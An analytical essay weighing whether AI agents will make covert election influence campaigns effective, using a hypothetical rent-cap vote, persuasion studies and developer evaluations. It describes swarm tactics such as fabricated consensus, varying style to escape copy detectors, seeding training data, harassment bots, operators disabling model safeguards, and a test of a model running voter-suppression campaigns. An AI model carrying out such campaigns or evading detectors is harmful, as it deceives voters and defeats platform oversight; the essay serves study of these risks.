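AI agents will probably make covert campaigns cheaper and more convincing. But the evidence so far suggests that their effect will depend mostly on how many people pay attention to them. The effect of a campaign on a vote is roughly the product of five factors:

votes switched = people reached × share who engage × persuasion effect × share of the effect that lasts × share that opponents fail to undo

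If one factor is tiny, the total stays small even when the others are large. Most trials of AI persuasion paid participants to engage, so they measured the persuasion effect but not how many people would have engaged without payment.

### The rent-cap vote with better bots

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion and engagement in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In one experiment, a chatbot built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

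The researchers then advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 to anyone who talked to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. The bots that Askari and colleagues ran on Twitter got replies at almost the same rate.

The table applies these figures to the landlords' campaign against the rent cap.

| Factor | Value | Where the value comes from | People left |
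|---|---|---|---|
| Residents reached | 90,000 | Invented | 90,000 |
| Share who have a conversation | 0.88% | Chen and colleagues' advertisement | 796 |
| Persuasion effect | 13 points | Chen and colleagues' experiment | 103 |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 38% | The same experiment (5 points out of 13) | 40 |
| Share that opponents fail to undo | 50% | Invented | 20 |

The campaign switches 20 votes. With 200,000 people voting and the cap ahead by 52% to 48%, the landlords need to switch 4,001 to win. The next table shows what happens if one factor improves and the rest stay the same.

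| Change | Votes switched |
|---|---|
| The bots reach all 200,000 voters | 44 |
| 10% of the residents reached have a conversation | 225 |
| The persuasion effect doubles to 26 points | 40 |
| The whole effect lasts until the vote | 52 |
| Opponents undo nothing | 40 |

The share of people who engage makes the most difference because it has the most room to grow. A persuasion effect of 26 points would be larger than the 21 points that Velez and colleagues got from an open conversation about a basic income. If every factor except engagement improved as in the table, the campaign would switch only about 460 votes. To win, the landlords would also need about 8% of all voters to have a conversation with a bot.

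This calculation leaves out residents who read a post but never reply, and they could matter more than those who do. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would carry over to an unskippable YouTube advertisement. Their median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. If the landlords' posts worked as well as such an advertisement, they would switch about 315 votes, or between 23 and 1,350 using the lowest and highest estimates. People can scroll past a bot's post, so the true figure is probably towards the lower end. Even so, a few hundred votes could decide a closer referendum.

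### What agents change

Lower model costs help bot operators less than they seem to. In Chen and colleagues' first advertising test, which didn't pay participants, each conversation cost $3.68, including about five cents to run the model. Nearly all the money went toward getting someone to start talking. A covert bot can avoid this expense by replying to people directly, but it still has to get their attention.

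Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison favors chatbots because it assumes that they persuade people as well in everyday life as in a survey, while the advertisements keep only 1% of their effect, the lowest of the experts' estimates. With the median estimate of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per voter. The researchers also found that chatbots were hard to scale up. Showing their advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield an estimated 57,000 votes.

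Fluent conversation is a clearer gain, since most older bots could not answer replies. Agents can also keep the same identity for months. A bot that has spent half a year giving useful advice in a tenants' forum might get far more replies than a stranger would, which would raise the factor that matters most. But the evidence on familiarity is not encouraging for operators. Velez and colleagues gave people a month to get used to an assistant, and its passing remarks about a basic income still barely changed their views.

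In the large trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring arguments to someone's age or party added less than one point to their persuasive effect. Agents may gain more by using this information to choose whom to approach. The Russian trolls of 2016 mostly reached strong Republicans, but an agent could search for people who say they are undecided.

Agents could also learn from responses, but small effects are hard to detect. Suppose 1% of residents answer one version of a message and 1.2% answer another. To detect that difference reliably, an operator would have to send each version to about 43,000 people, so a single test would require 86,000 of the city's 200,000 voters. An operator could accept less certainty or run the tests elsewhere. But because votes are secret, the agents would still be learning which messages get replies, not which ones change votes, and they might only get better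 at writing messages that landlords like.

### Enforcement and rivals

Platforms can cut a campaign's reach by removing its accounts. Meta finds AI in virtually every influence network it disrupts, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). Using AI therefore doesn't make a network undetectable, although nobody knows how many networks Meta misses. The Iranian operation in the article, apparently the one that *The New York Times* later described, sent its traffic through services in the United States and Canada to hide its origin. Meta called the operation's reach "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited", which is better than most state-backed campaigns.

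A manipulator's opponents can use AI agents too. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 simulations in which language models played every user in networks of 18 to 42 accounts. A single persuader generally moved the others towards its position. When a second persuader argued the opposite, the average opinion ended up close to the model's answer before any persuasion.

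That result suggests rival campaigns could largely cancel each other out, but it comes from models persuading copies of themselves. In Heo's experiments, simulated people changed their views on genetically modified food much more than real people did. Rivals also need to notice a campaign before they can answer it, and they may never see one carried out in private messages.

### The argument that swarms will be different

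Schroeder and colleagues think AI swarms could achieve what earlier operations could not. One operator could run thousands of personas that adapt to local conversations while following a common plan. The agents could map social networks to find receptive communities, and vary their slang, photos and posting times to escape detectors that look for copied behaviour. They could test versions of a message and spread the most effective ones. Because they need no rest or wages, they could stay in a community for years and gradually change how its members talk.

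Their main concern is fabricated consensus. Agents would join communities that have little contact, make the same point in each community's own style and like each other's posts. People would see what looks like agreement between groups that normally disagree, and some would adjust their views to fit in. The average of many people's guesses is often accurate, but only if the guesses are independent, and agents with a single operator are not independent of each other.

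Schroeder and colleagues read the null results from 2016 as evidence of the limits of human-run operations. The Internet Research Agency had to pay staff, could post only so fast and was slow to learn from its mistakes. They attribute its results only partly to these limits, and point out that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which the surveys of opinions and votes did not measure.

This reading is only partly convincing. Staff costs can explain why the agency didn't post more, but not why most of its posts went to a few people who already agreed with it. Posting ten times as much to the same audience would have changed little. Agents would have to reach more people who don't already agree. Schroeder and colleagues expect them to do this, but the exposed campaigns of 2026 mostly failed to.

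The evidence for fabricated consensus is also too weak to support the argument. Zerback and Töpfl found that a few fake comments can bias people's impression of public opinion, but no experiment has tested a crowd of agents that stays in a community for months. Schroeder and colleagues themselves describe the harms as conditional. They expect platform design to affect the outcome and note that people may move to smaller communities or rely more on verified news outlets.

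### The argument that attention is the limit

*Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that people have overestimated the influence of generative AI on elections. False content has no effect until someone sees it, and people's time is limited. Before language models arrived, the internet already contained more low-quality material than anyone could read, and much of it went unnoticed. People who consume a lot of misinformation usually look for it because it suits their views, so producing more of it changes little unless some of that demand was unmet.

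Simon and Altay also think that the source of a claim matters more than its production quality. A blurry phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a polished one from an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can hardly give an ordinary user a reputation like the BBC's, even though it can sharpen their video.

Their evidence on persuasion comes mostly from ordinary campaigns. In one experiment, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, and the effect on turnout was tiny. In another, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates. Repetition tends to make claims more believable in the laboratory, but repeated exposure to Donald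 Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less.

These experiments are good evidence that posting in large volumes would not have much effect. They are weaker evidence about agents, which, unlike advertisements, can answer objections and pose as neighbours. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with language models can change opinions, but doubt that many people would have such conversations without being paid. The results from Chen and colleagues' advertisements support that doubt.

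Writing in October 2026, DiResta accepts part of each argument. She thinks generative AI can increase the number and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but she leaves open what effect they have on public opinion.

### How each side could answer the other

The best reply to the sceptics is that agents may not need to build their own audience. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee, of misconduct. The video had links to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated falsehoods from it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Voters who would ignore a claim from an unfamiliar account might trust it when it comes from a search tool.

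Some operators seem to be targeting the training data of language models. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies its articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that the programs that collect this data will pick them up. How much this matters for elections depends on how many people ask chatbots about politics. Simon and Altay cite a 2025 survey in which only 7% of respondents used generative AI for news, but they expected the figure to rise.

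A campaign may also succeed by changing what people talk about. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University studied 11 invented stories that a Russian campaign, Storm-1516, had spread about the extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. One claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so the researchers could track the story by counting the posts on X that mentioned both. In the week after a story appeared, posts about it made up on average about 8% of all posts about him, Linvill said in an interview published by Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*.

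That is a large share, but the count would include people who mocked or debunked a story. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, which may have spread further than most. Sceptics could even cite the result in support of their view, because the campaign usually relied on influencers who already had followers. It shows that a false story can take over part of a conversation once it has good distribution, but not that a swarm could provide that distribution.

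The sceptics' best reply to Schroeder and colleagues is that a fake crowd, like a single bot, can influence people only if they see its posts and care about the opinions in them. Most people follow politics through a few sources they already trust, and a thousand unfamiliar accounts may have less influence than one trusted source. If swarms become common, people may also stop treating comments as a guide to public opinion.

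However, much of the sceptics' evidence predates these more capable agents. Simon and Altay reviewed the elections of 2023 and 2024, when campaigns used AI mainly to produce material. The two sides disagree mostly about what share of people would engage with the agents. Researchers could measure this by placing agents in consenting online communities for several months.

### What developers test

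AI companies have begun to test whether their models could run a whole influence campaign. Anthropic included such a test in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's safety evaluations. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test, describes a simulated social media platform with moderators and opponents who push back. In one scenario, the model had to use fake grassroots accounts to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, it had to identify divisions in a society and inflame them.

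Anthropic used versions of its models with less safety training to measure what they could do if they did not refuse. Each score is the average share of 70 success criteria that the model met.

| Scenario | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraging voters | 41.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% |
| Inflaming divisions | 34.0% | 33.7% | 42.1% |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was more capable than earlier models but still needed a lot of human direction for most steps. It was poor at managing networks of personas and coordinating what they posted. The version with full safety training refused both tasks from the start.

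A model's refusals protect the public only from people who use the version that refuses. According to Frenkel and colleagues, most of the groups behind the autonomous campaigns of 2026 had switched off their models' safeguards. Those agents ran whole campaigns, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's conclusion, because an agent can complete every step while doing most of them badly.

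Academic simulations have been larger. In a USC study, 500 agents on a simulated platform coordinated by themselves to promote a political candidate, according to the World Economic Forum. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) that such coordination is "already technically possible". *IO Factory* ran campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and recorded which agents saw each message and how their beliefs changed.

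A simulated platform can show whether agents are able to divide up work, keep their stories consistent and avoid a particular detector. Developers can use it to compare models under identical conditions, and researchers get complete records that no real platform would provide. The results are useful warnings about what operators could attempt.

Simulations can't provide the most important numbers for the rent-cap calculation. In *IO Factory*, beliefs are variables that change according to settings the researcher chooses, so a large shift may only mean that the settings allow one. Simulated users also read what appears in their feeds, while real users may miss posts because they are at work or using other apps. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that simulations could reveal the limits of a swarm's persuasive power. That seems too hopeful unless researchers first check the simulated users against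 real people.

Schroeder and colleagues also want standard tests of how persuasive leading models are, and an "AI Influence Observatory" to pool evidence from platforms and researchers, according to Harvard D3. The observatory would probably teach us more about influence than the tests, because researchers can measure how many people respond only in real campaigns.

### Harm without persuasion

Some bot campaigns don't depend on what share of people engage with them. Suppose the landlords stop trying to persuade the public and direct their 300 bots at the woman leading the effort to pass the rent cap. If each bot sends her ten abusive messages a day, she gets 3,000. The bots need to reach only one person, and she can't easily ignore them. If she withdraws, the cap loses its leading advocate even though no residents have changed their minds.

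Schroeder and colleagues warn that agents could make such harassment look spontaneous by giving every account its own voice and adapting to the target's replies. The target might leave public life before a platform discovered that the critics were fake. The Chinese operator whose reports OpenAI examined claimed to have silenced dissidents with large teams of staff, though OpenAI could not confirm most of those claims. Agents would let someone with a grudge and little money use the same tactic, so their largest early effect may be on harassment.

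Distrust is harder to measure. People who suspect that many accounts are fake may stop taking part in public discussions. Schroeder and colleagues expect some to move into private groups, which can be friendlier and safer but expose their members to fewer opposing views. Attention may also shift towards celebrities and politicians, because their fame is evidence that they are real people. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators might welcome being caught, since news that a debate was full of bots can cause as much confusion as the bots themselves.

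Simon and Altay argue that alarmist talk about AI and elections could itself reduce trust in democracy. Experiments by Yan and colleagues fit this concern: participants who spent a few minutes looking for bots came to believe that bots were more common and more influential. Platforms and journalists still have to expose campaigns, but they could limit the damage by reporting how few real people a campaign reached.
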